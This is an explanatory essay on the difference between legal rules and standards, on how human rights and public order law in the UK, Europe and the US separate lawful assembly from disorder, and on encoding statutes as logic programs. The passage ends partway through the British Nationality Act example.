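# Encoding legal standards into automated decision rules: lawful assembly, disorder and the cases that need human judgement

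## What is the difference between a legal rule and a legal standard?

Lawmakers can regulate the same conduct with a rule or a standard. To keep cars slow in a village street, they can set a limit of 50 km/h or impose a duty to drive reasonably. The speed limit is a rule, a legal norm whose content lawmakers mostly settle before the conduct occurs. The duty to drive reasonably is a standard, a legal norm whose content stays mostly open until someone applies it, perhaps first a police officer at the roadside and later a court.

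The difference between a rule and a standard matters when enforcement is automated. A rule-based system is a program that makes decisions by applying explicit if-then conditions to recorded facts. It can easily apply a speed limit, such as "if the recorded speed is above 50, issue a fine". It cannot apply a requirement to drive "reasonably" until a person replaces that word with conditions the program can test, which means deciding what weight to give fog, an empty road or a nearby school. Public order law contains many such words. Police use terms like "peaceful" to tell a lawful assembly (a gathering of people for a shared purpose, such as a march or a vigil) from disorder, which makes assemblies a hard test for writing law as code.

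Standards are easy to confuse with discretion, which is an official's legal freedom to choose whether and how to act once a power is available. An officer who records a car at 56 km/h in a 50 km/h zone is applying a rule, and may use discretion to let the driver off with a warning. An officer deciding whether 45 km/h in fog was reasonable is applying a standard, and is still working out whether the driver broke the law. Automation can affect standards and discretion separately. A camera that fines every driver over 50 km/h removes the officer's discretion to give warnings but leaves the speed limit unchanged.

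Montana once had an open-ended traffic law that required driving to be "reasonable" and "prudent" but set no numerical limit. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) cites this requirement as an example of a legal text that may have no clear applications. A Montana court struck it down in 1998.

Most laws fall somewhere between a pure rule and a pure standard. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow (1997) reduces the distinction to timing. A rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets it afterwards. A list of chemicals that nobody may release into the water supply is a rule. A ban on releasing "hazardous substances" is a standard, because a court decides which substances are hazardous after the release. But a statute can also give a partial list or name the criteria a court should use, and each addition makes it more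 rule-like. A standard can also work like a rule without any change in its wording. If everyone knows that courts will follow a recent government study on dangerous chemicals, the ban on "hazardous substances" works almost exactly like a list. By the same reasoning, a long run of court decisions can give a vague-looking term a good deal of fixed content, which a programmer who reads only the statute will miss.

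Kaplow also warns against assuming that standards are subtler than rules. A tax code consists of rules, and it draws far finer distinctions than a jury would if asked to set an appropriate tax. A court applying a standard can in principle consider everything, but in an ordinary negligence dispute over a modest sum, nobody pays for the expert studies this would require.

### Vehicles in the park

If rules get their content in advance, one would like to know how much of the work their words can do unaided. The best-known argument about this began with a lecture that the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave at Harvard in 1957. In the printed version, Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers an automobile. It is much less plain whether it covers bicycles, roller skates,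 toy automobiles or aeroplanes. (The aeroplane is less whimsical than it looks. Schauer thinks Hart almost certainly took the example from a 1931 case in the US Supreme Court about whether a stolen aeroplane counted as a vehicle.)

Hart argued that a general word must have some standard instances that raise no doubt, because otherwise people could not use it to communicate a rule. He called these the core of settled meaning. Around the core lies a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instances and lack others. Logic can't settle these cases. Before anyone can deduce that the rule forbids roller skates, someone has to decide that roller skates are vehicles for the purpose of the rule, and take responsibility for what follows. "Fact situations do not await us neatly labeled, creased, and folded," Hart wrote. A rule-based system receives only labelled facts,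 so whoever fills in the "vehicle" field makes the decision Hart described.

Hart was criticising the American legal realists, who he thought had studied so many difficult appeals that they took all law to be uncertain, but it was Lon Fuller (1958) who replied, in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*. Fuller accepted that some cases are hard and others easy, but he objected to Hart's explanation of the easy ones. He argued that the rule seems to apply automatically to a noisy car only because we can see that the car must stay out whether the aim is to keep the park quiet or to protect people strolling in it. We have already considered the rule's purpose without noticing. He then described a case in which the purpose is less helpful. Some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other citizens think it an eyesore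 and invoke the rule against vehicles. Fuller asked whether the truck falls in the core or the penumbra.

Fuller used the truck memorial to argue that nobody can tell what a rule covers, even in its core, without asking what the rule is for. Schauer thinks the example shows only that clear words can produce a silly result, and he seems to be right. The truck raises a problem only because it is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule. The word "vehicle" therefore has some meaning before anyone asks about the rule's purpose. Schauer's reading is the more worrying one for a programmer, because a coder can correctly mark the truck as a vehicle and the program will then keep out the memorial.

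Schauer recounts Hart's answer, which came in stages. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart wrote that legal rules are always open to exceptions that nobody can list in advance, as though each rule ended in "unless". In the preface to a 1983 collection of his essays, he also conceded that the line between core and penumbra need not lie in the language of the rule, and that a legal system could draw it by purpose or intent. Such a system might well let the truck in. On Schauer's reading, Hart still disagreed with Fuller that reading a rule by its purpose is a necessary part of anything that deserves the name of law, and held only that a legal system may do this, and perhaps should.

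Schauer thinks Hart conceded too much with the "unless". Sometimes the words of a rule produce a bad result, and a legal system accepts it so that judges, bureaucrats and police officers can't rewrite the rule whenever they think, perhaps wrongly, that they know better. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whom to trust with exceptions, which the example can't settle.

Open texture is different from ordinary vagueness. "Bald" is vague because some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and we already know that such cases will arise. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann pointed out that even a word with no doubtful cases today can acquire one later. He called this open texture, meaning that some future case will always leave the application of a general word unsettled. Schauer illustrates it with J. L. Austin's example of a bird that meets every known test for being a goldfinch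 and then explodes. No definition, however long, could have prepared us for that bird. Lawyers often use "open texture" as a synonym for vagueness, a habit for which Schauer partly blames Hart. The distinction matters in drafting because added detail can reduce vagueness but cannot remove open texture.

Some legal terms have hardly any core of settled meaning. Schauer's examples include "unreasonable" searches and the "best interests" of a child. These evaluative terms call for a judgement of value or degree, so Hart's picture of a solid centre with a fuzzy edge fits them badly. Precedent aside, every application of such a term takes the kind of judgement that "vehicle" needs only in borderline cases.

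### Catching too much and too little

Fuller's article has another example, which is less famous than the truck but more useful for most purposes. A statute makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station, and is evidently meant to stop people from spending the night there. Police bring two men before a judge. One is a passenger who had fallen asleep sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. The other had brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but the police reached him before he fell asleep.

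Read literally, the statute makes the passenger guilty. This is over-inclusion, because the rule covers conduct that its purpose gives no reason to prohibit. The man with the blanket is not guilty, which is under-inclusion, because the rule misses conduct that its purpose plainly covers. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the man with the blanket and released the passenger would be unfaithful to the law, and he clearly thinks not. Schauer prefers this example to the truck because sleep is a physiological state and the passenger was in it, so nobody can avoid the problem by arguing over the word.

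A program whose only condition is "the person was asleep" gives the wrong result for both men, even if it detects sleep perfectly. Adding conditions might help. The drafter could exempt anyone holding a ticket, which would free the passenger, but the man with the blanket could then buy the cheapest ticket to qualify. Kaplow notes the same problem in tax law, where people devise elaborate schemes to get around simple commands, so some complexity may be unavoidable.

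### What each one costs

Since both rules and standards go wrong in some cases, the choice between them depends partly on cost. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) sets out the economics. Rules typically cost more to create because somebody has to work out the right content beforehand, for example by studying the road and measuring the traffic before setting a speed limit of 50 rather than 40. Standards cost less to create but more to use, because each driver has to guess what "reasonably" requires and each court has to work it out again from the evidence.

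The case for a rule is therefore stronger the more often the law will be applied, because the cost of writing the law is incurred once and the cost of applying it recurs with every case. Let W be the extra cost of creating a rule rather than a standard, and A the amount the rule saves each time someone applies it. The rule costs less overall once the number of cases exceeds W divided by A.

Suppose, for example, that a speed limit costs 200,000 euros to create and 50 euros per case to apply, while a duty to drive reasonably costs 20,000 euros to create and 950 euros per case to apply, because there are witnesses to hear. Then W is 180,000, A is 900, and the total costs of the two forms are equal at 200 cases.

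| Cases (invented figures) | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | €202,500 | €67,500 |
| 200 | €210,000 | €210,000 |
| 1,000 | €250,000 | €970,000 |

The sum leaves out mistakes, and they can change the answer. Say that the rule gives the wrong result in 2% of cases, through over- or under-inclusion, and that each wrong result does 5,000 euros' worth of harm. That adds 100 euros to the average cost of a case, so A falls to 800 and the break-even point moves to 225 cases. If the rule went wrong in 18% of cases, the errors would eat up the whole saving of 900 euros, and the rule would never break even however many cases came along. (This assumes that courts applying the standard make no mistakes, which is generous to courts.)

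The sum also leaves out the effect on drivers, which strengthens the case for rules. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. A driver can read a speed limit off a sign, but would have to predict what a court will think if the law only required reasonable driving.

Automation also favours rules over standards. If a camera and a program cut the cost of applying the speed limit from 50 euros to almost nothing, the rule becomes nearly 50 euros cheaper per case relative to a standard. But the program does not reduce the cost of working out what the limit should be. Where the law supplies only a standard, someone still has to work out a rule before a rule-based system can run.

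Speeding offences are frequent and much alike, so a rule suits them. Large assemblies are rarer, and a fixed test tends to miss the differences between a funeral procession, a strike picket and a football crowd. On Kaplow's reasoning, this is why lawmakers use standards for assemblies.

### Four sources of doubt

An official may call a case unclear for any of four different reasons. An invented by-law illustrates them: "Gatherings of twelve or more persons with amplified music or speeches may not take place in the park after dusk."

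The facts may be uncertain even when the legal text is clear. For example, an officer counts eleven people around a loudspeaker and sees another person nearby who may or may not be with them. The officer needs a better view or a witness to establish whether that person is part of the group.

A legal term may be vague at its edge. If a council's provision applies from dusk, an officer may know the exact time and the exact number of people present and still be unsure whether it applies as the light fades. Measuring the light more carefully won't settle the question, because "dusk" has no sharp boundary. The council could replace "dusk" with the official time of sunset. It would then have a rule on that point, but the rule would cover some cases it shouldn't and miss some it should cover, for example on dark afternoons.

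"Amplified" may describe only the music, in which case the by-law bans every speech after dusk, or it may also describe the speeches, in which case a speaker without a microphone may carry on. Lawyers call this ambiguity. It differs from vagueness in that each reading can be precise. Here the two readings give opposite answers about a vigil at which someone reads out names without amplification, so somebody has to choose between them.

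Finally, the case may be one that nobody foresaw. Two hundred people dance in the park at night in near silence, each listening to loud music through wireless headphones. The music is literally amplified, but if the council wanted quiet, it has no reason to object. As with Fuller's truck, the words of the rule apply well enough, but the result looks wrong.

Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, divides uncertainty differently, into uncertainty about the law, about the facts and about how someone will apply the law to the facts. That scheme suits a person trying to predict a court, but it helps someone writing a program to split the legal doubts by cause, because different causes need different remedies. A camera might show how many people were standing by the loudspeaker, but it can't settle what "amplified" describes. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, draws on the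 organisational theorist Karl Weick to argue that more data will not end a disagreement between people who have the same information but interpret it differently. Li also concludes that AI cannot help with conflicts of interpretation, a much stronger claim that the paper supports with social theory and not with tests of any system.

An ordinary rule-based system returns an answer in all four situations unless its author has built in some way of declining. If the text is vague or ambiguous, the author settles the doubt for every later case when writing the code. The unforeseen case is worse, because the author didn't know there was anything to settle. *Fundamental Limits on Automation of Legal Reasoning*, a set of research notes on legal software, uses Hart's park example to explain why. Suppose the program's only two inputs are whether the thing is a vehicle and whether it is in the park.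 If an ambulance arrives, a human expert would see at once that the kind of vehicle matters and would look for an exception. The program has no field for recording that the vehicle is an ambulance, so its data can't show that the answer is strange. The notes suggest using such systems only for questions where extra factors are unlikely to matter, which is sensible advice but rules out much of public order law. They add that the same limits may not apply to machine learning.

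### Terms left open on purpose

Many lawyers treat doubts of this kind as drafting failures, at least when the doubt is about the law itself. Muchmore cites judges, scholars and journalists who regard legal uncertainty as a sign of bad design. One of them, Justice Louis Brandeis, wrote in 1932 that in most matters it is more important to settle the law than to settle it correctly. People who have to plan around a law have good reason to agree with him.

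Muchmore argues, against the general view, that pockets of legal uncertainty are often desirable in a regulatory system and that there are limits to how far anyone could remove them. Rules multiply and begin to conflict, and judges under pressure to do justice in the case before them bend the rule to fit. Past a certain point, adding detail makes it harder to know what the law requires. He also observes that arguments for certainty are rarely neutral about who gains from it and often disguise a dispute over who should get what.

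Legislators therefore have good reasons to write "reasonable" instead of an exact rule. The cases may be too few or too varied to justify the work of writing one, as in the lower range of the invented calculation above. Or lawmakers may not want people to plan around an exact limit. Muchmore cites an article by Yuval Feldman and Shahar Lifshitz, who argue that uncertainty is useful when lawmakers want legal rules to have less influence on what people decide beforehand. A driver can plan to stay at 49 km/h under a limit of 50, even in fog, but can't plan that way under a duty to drive reasonably.

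Legislatures leave some terms open by oversight, and readers often can't tell which ones from the text alone. But when a legislature left a word open so that officers and courts could respond to each case, a programmer who codes it as a number reverses that choice, even if the number is sensible.

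## When does the law treat a gathering as disorder?

No single legal test separates a lawful assembly from disorder. Suppose two hundred people sit down in a main road and refuse to move. Their protest is probably peaceful under human rights law. The police may still have the power to move them, and none of them is guilty of riot. These conclusions are consistent because they concern different questions: whether the right of assembly protects the protesters, whether the police may intervene, and whether a particular person has committed a crime. Anyone who wants a program to detect "disorder" has to decide which of these questions it should answer.

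### What makes an assembly peaceful

Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined, recognises the right of peaceful assembly. The most detailed official guide to this right is *General comment No. 37* (2020) by the UN Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts who monitor how states apply the treaty. The Committee's comments do not bind states as the treaty does, but they explain how the Committee interprets the text.

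Under the Committee's two-stage analysis, an official first decides whether a person is taking part in a peaceful assembly. If so, Article 21 protects that person, and the official must then decide whether any restriction on the assembly is legitimate. The police can therefore restrict even an assembly that everyone agrees is peaceful, as long as they can justify the restriction.

"Peaceful" here means non-violent, and the Committee defines violence fairly narrowly. Violence typically means that participants use physical force against others that is likely to cause injury, death or serious damage to property. Pushing, shoving, holding up traffic and disrupting people's daily activities don't count. A march remains peaceful even if its organisers fail to meet a domestic legal requirement, such as notifying the authorities.

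The Committee accepts that the line between peaceful and violent assemblies is not always clear, but it presumes that an assembly is peaceful. An official who can't tell whether a crowd has turned violent should therefore treat it as peaceful until there is better evidence.

The Committee holds that isolated acts of violence should not be attributed to the other participants, to the organisers or to the assembly as a whole. If three people in a march of two thousand throw bottles, only those three lose the protection of Article 21. The Committee describes assembly as an individual right that people exercise together, so it makes sense to assess each participant separately.

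Once violence is "manifestly widespread" within a gathering, Article 21 no longer protects participation in it. The Committee gives no number or percentage for "widespread", so someone has to judge the cases that fall between three people throwing bottles and two thousand.

Violence by the police, agents provocateurs working for the authorities, hostile onlookers or counter-demonstrators doesn't make the assembly itself violent. An aerial photograph of a fight at the edge of a march could therefore show either a peaceful or a violent assembly, depending on who is fighting. Carrying gas masks, helmets or even objects that could serve as weapons is not necessarily enough to show that someone is violent. The Committee wants officials to consider local law and customs, any evidence of violent intent, and the risk the objects pose.

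However, the Committee allows the authorities to treat particular participants as violent before any violence occurs if they have credible evidence that those people are inciting violence that is likely to follow, intend violence and plan to act on it, or are about to become violent.

### Peaceful but disruptive

Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects peaceful assembly, and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights bind the states they concern. *Kudrevičius and Others v. Lithuania* (2015) deals with a protest that was peaceful but very disruptive.

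In May 2003, Lithuanian farmers had permits to protest in selected places. They then blocked three main roads, causing major traffic disruption. *Case of Kudrevičius and Others v. Lithuania*, a summary by the European Foundation of Human Rights, reports that prosecutors charged the farmers who brought the case with rioting and that the courts gave them 60-day custodial sentences, suspended for a year. They also had to get permission before leaving home for more than seven days.

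The case went to the Grand Chamber, which hears the Court's most important cases. According to the Human Rights Guide's summary, *Kudrevičius and Others v. Lithuania*, the judges held that the blockade was a peaceful protest and that Article 11 protected it. They said that any demonstration in a public place is likely to cause some disruption, which the authorities must tolerate to a degree. Yet they found unanimously that Lithuania had not violated Article 11, because the farmers had blocked the roads deliberately, caused far more disruption than an ordinary demonstration does, and received light sentences.

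The European Court of Human Rights considered the conduct "peaceful" even though a Lithuanian court had found it to be "rioting", and the convictions stood. The domestic offence and the human right use different tests, so a riot conviction doesn't settle whether a protest was peaceful under human rights law, and protesters can be punished even if it was.

Rutter and Rayée (2015), two law students at Ghent University, argued that applying the principles of this judgment generally would reduce Article 11's protection. Their worry is reasonable, because sit-ins and blockades are disruptive on purpose. If courts give such protests little weight for that reason, the protesters' Article 11 right will rarely change the outcome.

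### Riot, violent disorder and affray

Criminal law in England and Wales starts from narrower questions. The *Public Order Act 1986* abolished the old common law offences of riot, rout, unlawful assembly and affray and created new ones. Riot, in section 1, has five main elements:

- Twelve or more people are present together.
- They use or threaten unlawful violence, though not necessarily at the same time.
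- They do so for a common purpose, which a court may infer from their conduct.
- Their conduct, taken together, would make a person of reasonable firmness at the scene fear for their own safety.
- The accused used violence for the common purpose, and either intended to use violence or was aware that their conduct might be violent.

Violent disorder (section 2) and affray (section 3) also use the test of the person of reasonable firmness, but apply to smaller groups.

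| | Riot | Violent disorder | Affray |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum number using or threatening violence | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Common purpose | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Violence towards property | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| Who is guilty | Those who use violence for the common purpose | Those who use or threaten violence | Those who use or threaten violence towards another person |
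| Maximum prison term | 10 years | 5 years | 3 years |

Riot requires at least twelve people, but they need not all be guilty of it. Suppose that eleven people threaten violence for a common purpose and a twelfth throws a brick for the same purpose. All twelve count towards the required number, because section 1 covers threats as well as violence. Only the brick-thrower is guilty of riot as a principal offender, because that requires using violence. The other eleven may be guilty of violent disorder, which covers threats. The general law on helping or encouraging a crime can also make people who used no violence guilty of riot. Under section 6, a person who lacks the mental element for riot, and so can't be convicted of it, still counts towards the twelve.

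A prosecutor must therefore prove facts about both the group and the individual. Someone standing among the twelve with a placard has not committed riot merely by being there. This is close to the UN Human Rights Committee's approach to isolated violence, although the English rule comes from the definition of a crime.

Section 8 defines violence broadly. It covers violent conduct towards property, except in affray, and it doesn't require anyone to suffer injury or anything to break. The statute's own example is a missile that could injure someone but misses or falls short. The UN Committee's definition is narrower in one respect, because force against property has to threaten serious damage. Kicking a shop door without denting it might be violence under section 8, and it would probably not be violence under Article 21. (It would still take a good deal more to make a riot.)

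The offences mix rules with standards. "Twelve or more persons" is a rule with a fixed meaning, even if counting people in a moving crowd is difficult. The "person of reasonable firmness" is a standard. The statute makes clear that no such person need be at the scene or even be likely to be there, so a court has to imagine someone neither timid nor unusually brave and decide whether that person would have been afraid. Evidence that real bystanders fled is relevant, but it can't settle the question, and neither can evidence that they stayed to film. The word "unlawful" also requires judgement, because people who use reasonable force to defend themselves are not using unlawful violence.

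A prosecution for riot requires the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the prosecution service. So even when all the elements of the offence are present, an official has discretion over whether the case goes to court.

### Powers to impose conditions

The police can act before anyone commits an offence. Section 12 of the 1986 Act lets a senior officer impose conditions on a public procession, such as a different route, and section 14 does the same for other public assemblies. The officer must reasonably believe that the event may lead to serious disorder, serious damage to property or "serious disruption to the life of the community". The powers also apply if the organisers aim to intimidate people into not doing something they have a right to do. Amendments in 2022 extended the powers to some kinds of noise.

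These tests concern an officer's belief about the future, so a march can meet them before it begins, or without anyone ever threatening violence. The officer need only believe that serious disruption "may" result, not that it is likely, and the Act sets no probability for "may". A participant who breaches a police condition commits an offence if they knew or ought to have known about the condition, and risks a fine. An organiser who breaches one risks prison.

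Parliament has tried to make "serious disruption" more specific by listing examples. They include a "significant" delay in getting a time-sensitive product to consumers and "prolonged" disruption of access to essential goods or services, such as food, fuel, transport, schools and health care. In Kaplow's terms, such a list makes a standard more like a rule. But the list replaces "serious" with "significant" and "prolonged", which also require judgement, and it isn't exhaustive. An officer who knows that a march will close the road to a hospital for forty minutes still has to decide whether that is "prolonged".

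The noise provisions seem better suited to measurement. When deciding whether noise may have a significant impact on people nearby, the officer must consider how many people it is likely to affect, how long the impact will last and how intense it will be. A program could at least estimate the first two. But the Act sets no threshold for any of the three, and no rule for weighing a few very distressed people against many who are mildly annoyed.

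### The dispute over "serious disruption"

The 2022 amendments also let the Home Secretary, the UK's interior minister, change the examples by regulations. Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power because it lets a minister alter an Act of Parliament without a new Act. The minister could define any aspect of "serious disruption" and give examples of what did and did not count, subject to a vote in each House.

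In 2023 the Home Secretary, Suella Braverman, used the power to make regulations that let the police restrict protests where the disruption was "more than minor". JURIST's *UK court of appeal confirms anti-protest law is unlawful* reports that the House of Lords had already rejected similar provisions when the government tried to put them into an Act.

The National Council for Civil Liberties, a campaigning organisation known as Liberty, challenged the regulations and won in the High Court in *National Council for Civil Liberties v Secretary of State* (2024). The government lost its appeal in *R (National Council for Civil Liberties) v Secretary of State* (2025). According to ICLR's law report of the appeal, *Rex (National Council for Civil Liberties) v Secretary of State* (2025), one issue was whether a power to make provision about the meaning of "serious disruption" allowed the minister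 to lower the threshold set by those words. The courts held that it did not, so the regulations were ultra vires, meaning that the minister had no legal power to make them.

The wording mattered because a march that delays a bus route by 15 minutes may cause more than minor disruption, but few people would call that disruption serious. A definition can settle borderline cases, but at some point it changes a word's meaning instead of clarifying it. Liberty (2025) welcomed the ruling and called on the government to review every arrest made under the regulations.

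The ruling is a problem for anyone who hopes to define "serious" with a number. A Home Secretary could not lower the threshold for "serious disruption", even with an express power to define the phrase and the approval of both Houses. A contractor who codes serious disruption as any delay of more than ten minutes has no such power. The number might be useful to prompt an officer to look at a case, but the legal test would still be the one in the statute.

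### The law after June 2026

The threshold is still "serious disruption" in late 2026, but the Crime and Policing Act 2026 changed what an officer must count towards it. Since 29 June, a senior officer considering a march must take account of the cumulative disruption from other processions and assemblies in the same area, whether past, present or planned. This applies even if the events share no organiser, cause or participant.

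The change responds to a gap in the earlier law. In 2019 the Metropolitan Police imposed a condition on all assemblies linked to the "Autumn Uprising", a series of protests across London by the climate group Extinction Rebellion. *Understanding Your Protest Rights Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a guide by the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen, describes how Baroness Jones and others challenged the condition. The court held that the police could not treat gatherings separated by time and distance as a single assembly, even if one organisation coordinated them. The 2023 regulations also contained provisions on cumulative disruption, which lost effect along with the rest of the regulations.

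The new Act requires an officer who is deciding about one gathering to consider the disruption from others, but it doesn't turn them into one assembly. The firm's view that the Act reverses the 2019 ruling therefore seems slightly too strong. The duty affects only the test for imposing conditions, although the firm claims that it also now lets an officer prohibit a march entirely. A ban on processions needs a separate order under section 13, which depends on a risk of serious public disorder and requires the Home Secretary's consent.

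The UK government's factsheet on the new police powers, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), argues that several protests, each lawful on its own, can together cause prolonged disruption to people who live or work nearby. Someone whose street closes every Saturday for three months may well agree. Human Rights Watch's *New UK Law Includes Stifling New Protest Measures* (2026) objects that the police could restrict a climate protest because of an unrelated anti-war march several days earlier. It adds that protest movements rarely succeed quickly and often depend on their cumulative impact. Both points are correct but incomplete, and the disagreement is largely about who should bear the burden of repeated protest.

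The Act defines "area" as whatever area the senior officer considers appropriate, having regard to the nature and extent of the disruption. Human Rights Watch also complains that the Act does not define the term, and this definition hardly answers the complaint. An officer who draws a wide boundary will include more protests and so find more disruption, and the law sets no fixed boundary to compare it with. A program could add up the disruption within an area once someone had drawn the boundary, but the choice of boundary might decide the result.

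Officers can now also impose conditions where a protest near a place of worship may intimidate people of reasonable firmness and so deter them from religious activities there, even if the organisers did not intend this. Commanders in off-site control rooms can now impose conditions on a live protest; previously, only the most senior officer at the scene could. The government's reason is that these commanders often have a fuller picture of events. They may also depend more heavily on cameras and other people's reports than an officer at the scene would.

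The 2026 Act also combines a judgement with a rule. It created an offence of concealing one's identity at a protest, which applies only in a locality that an officer has designated. Designation requires a judgement about the event, because an inspector must reasonably believe, among other things, that a protest there is likely to involve offences or has already done so. After that, the offence is much more mechanical. A person in the locality commits it by wearing something that conceals their identity, unless they have a defence based on health, religion or work. A peaceful protester whose scarf hides their face can commit it, whereas the UN Committee would not treat a face covering as enough to show that its wearer was violent.

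### Having a power and using it

Under sections 12 and 14, the officer "may" impose conditions once the test for them is met, but can also decide to do nothing. Any conditions must appear to the officer to be necessary to prevent the disorder, damage, disruption or other harm in question, and under the Human Rights Act 1998 the police must respect the rights to free expression and peaceful assembly. The government accepts in its factsheet that officers must show that restrictions are necessary and proportionate, and that people can challenge their decisions.

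Proportionality has a fairly settled structure in UK law. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), a case about financial sanctions, the Supreme Court set out four questions:

- Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
- Does the measure have a rational connection to that aim?
- Could a less intrusive measure achieve the aim without unacceptably compromising it?
- Does the benefit of the measure outweigh its effect on the people whose rights it limits?

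For example, a march might be due to pass a hospital's only ambulance entrance. The senior officer reasonably believes that it may block access for two hours, which is enough for the power to exist. The officer could send the march to an industrial estate three kilometres away, move it one street over, or leave the route alone and keep a lane open for ambulances. All three would protect the hospital. If the lane would work, the industrial estate fails the third question. It probably fails the fourth as well, because the people the marchers want to reach would not see them. The UN Committee similarly says that protesters should as far as possible be within "sight and sound" of their target audience.

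An alert that reads "serious disruption: threshold met" may be correct that the power exists, but it doesn't settle whether or how the officer should use it. That depends on the alternatives that day, including how many officers are available to keep the lane open.

Legislatures can do some of this weighing in advance. In 2022 the UK Supreme Court upheld a bill that restricted protest near abortion clinics in Northern Ireland. It held that courts did not have to assess proportionality in every prosecution, because the terms of the offence already struck an acceptable balance. A fixed rule about protest can therefore be compatible with human rights. But sections 12 and 14 leave the officer to choose the conditions, so the weighing has to happen each time.

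Human Rights Watch fears that the duty on cumulative disruption will lead officers to restrict protests without assessing whether each restriction is necessary. The Human Rights Act still requires restrictions to be justified in law, so the fear is better understood as being about how officers will apply the duty in practice. An officer who has counted many earlier protests may be tempted to treat their number as reason enough to restrict the next one.

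### Rioters and bystanders in the United States

American federal law defines riot differently from the Public Order Act. Under section 2102 of Title 18 of the US Code, a riot is a public disturbance involving an act of violence by at least one person in a group of three or more. The act must injure another person or damage another's property, or present a clear and present danger of doing so. Threats of such violence can also qualify if someone in the group can carry them out immediately.

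This definition describes an event. If one person in a crowd of three hundred smashes a shop window, the disturbance might meet the definition even if the other 299 do nothing violent. In England the same facts would not amount to riot, which needs twelve people using or threatening violence. But the American definition doesn't make anyone guilty by itself. The federal offence, in section 2101, requires among other things that the accused travelled across state lines, or used something like the post or telephone, for a purpose such as inciting or taking part in a riot.

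The First Amendment, which protects speech and peaceful assembly, limits such laws. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken at a rally about possible "revengeance" against the government. The Court held that a state may not punish people for advocating force or lawbreaking unless their speech is directed to inciting imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. In *United States v. Miselis* (2020), a federal appeals court applied this test to the riot statute. The court struck out words that made it a crime to "encourage" or "promote" a riot, because people can do either without inciting imminent lawless action, and left the rest of the statute in force.

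Intent, imminence and likelihood all depend on context, so even a perfect transcript may not settle whether speech was incitement. The same angry sentence may be incitement when spoken to a crowd outside a courthouse but not in a lecture the week before.

In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that nobody is liable merely for belonging to a group in which some members were violent. From 1966, black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, boycotted white merchants to demand racial equality. Most acted peacefully, but some used violence or threats against people who broke the boycott. The merchants sued, and a state court held the NAACP (a civil rights organisation) and many individuals liable for more than a million dollars in lost earnings. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment, holding that the merchants could recover only losses caused by unlawful conduct.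 To hold a person liable for association alone, a court would have to find that the group itself had unlawful goals and that the person specifically intended to further them.

Florida's 2021 riot statute, passed after the nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, tested this principle. It made a person guilty of riot for wilfully participating in a violent public disturbance involving an assembly of three or more people, "acting with a common intent to assist each other in violent and disorderly conduct", resulting in injury, damage or imminent danger. The grammar leaves unclear who must have the common intent. If the phrase describes the accused, a peaceful protester is safe, but if it describes only the three or more other people, someone who stayed at a protest after others turned violent could perhaps be guilty of riot for "participating".

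Dream Defenders, a racial justice group, and several other organisations challenged the statute. In September 2021 a federal judge blocked its enforcement with a preliminary injunction, finding that the statute was probably too vague and too broad to be constitutional. Florida's governor appealed, arguing that the statute did not apply to peaceful protesters. In 2023 the federal appeals court asked the Florida Supreme Court what the definition meant, because state courts have final authority on the meaning of state law.

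The Florida court answered in June 2024 that the statute does not cover a person who is present at a violent protest but neither engages in violent and disorderly conduct nor intends to help others do so. The appeals court lifted the injunction later that year. The legislature had not changed the definition in the meantime, so a programmer working from the same text in 2021 could have coded the bystander as a rioter and cited a federal judge's doubts in support.

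## How is a legal provision written as a program?

The usual way to write a legal provision as a program is to split it into predicates (conditions that are each true or false of a case), join them with "and", "or" and "not", add the exceptions, connect the predicates to data, and test the program on cases with known answers. A programmer may have to interpret a condition before coding it. Anyone coding Florida's riot statute in 2021, for example, would have had to decide who must share the "common intent". Most statutes require many smaller decisions of this kind.

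*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) is the founding example. It describes how a team at Imperial College London put most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into the kind of logic behind Prolog, a programming language in which a program is a collection of if-then rules. The Act suited an experiment because it was fairly self-contained and, in the summer of 1983, too new to have any case law. A student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in two months without expert legal help.

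### From a section to a rule

Under section 1(1), a person born in the UK after the Act came into force is a citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent was a British citizen or was settled in the UK. In simplified notation:

```
citizen(X) if
    born_in_uk(X)
    and birth_date(X, D)
    and D is on or after commencement
    and parent(P, X)
    and (citizen_on(P, D) or settled_on(P, D))
```

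X and P stand for any two people and D for any date. Section 50 defines "settled", so the term needs its own rule. The programmer keeps replacing defined terms with their definitions until only terms the Act doesn't define are left.

Whether those remaining terms are true has to be established from outside the Act. The 1986 program calculates some of them, such as whether one date is later than another, and can look others up in a database. For the rest, it prompts the user. To establish whether Peter is a citizen, it works backwards from that conclusion, requesting his date and place of birth, then his father's name, and so on. The user can display the rule that made a question necessary, or the whole chain of rules behind an answer. Later notations are easier to read. *Logical English for Law* (Kowalski, Dávila and colleagues, 2023) describes one that a person can follow with only a reading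 knowledge of English.

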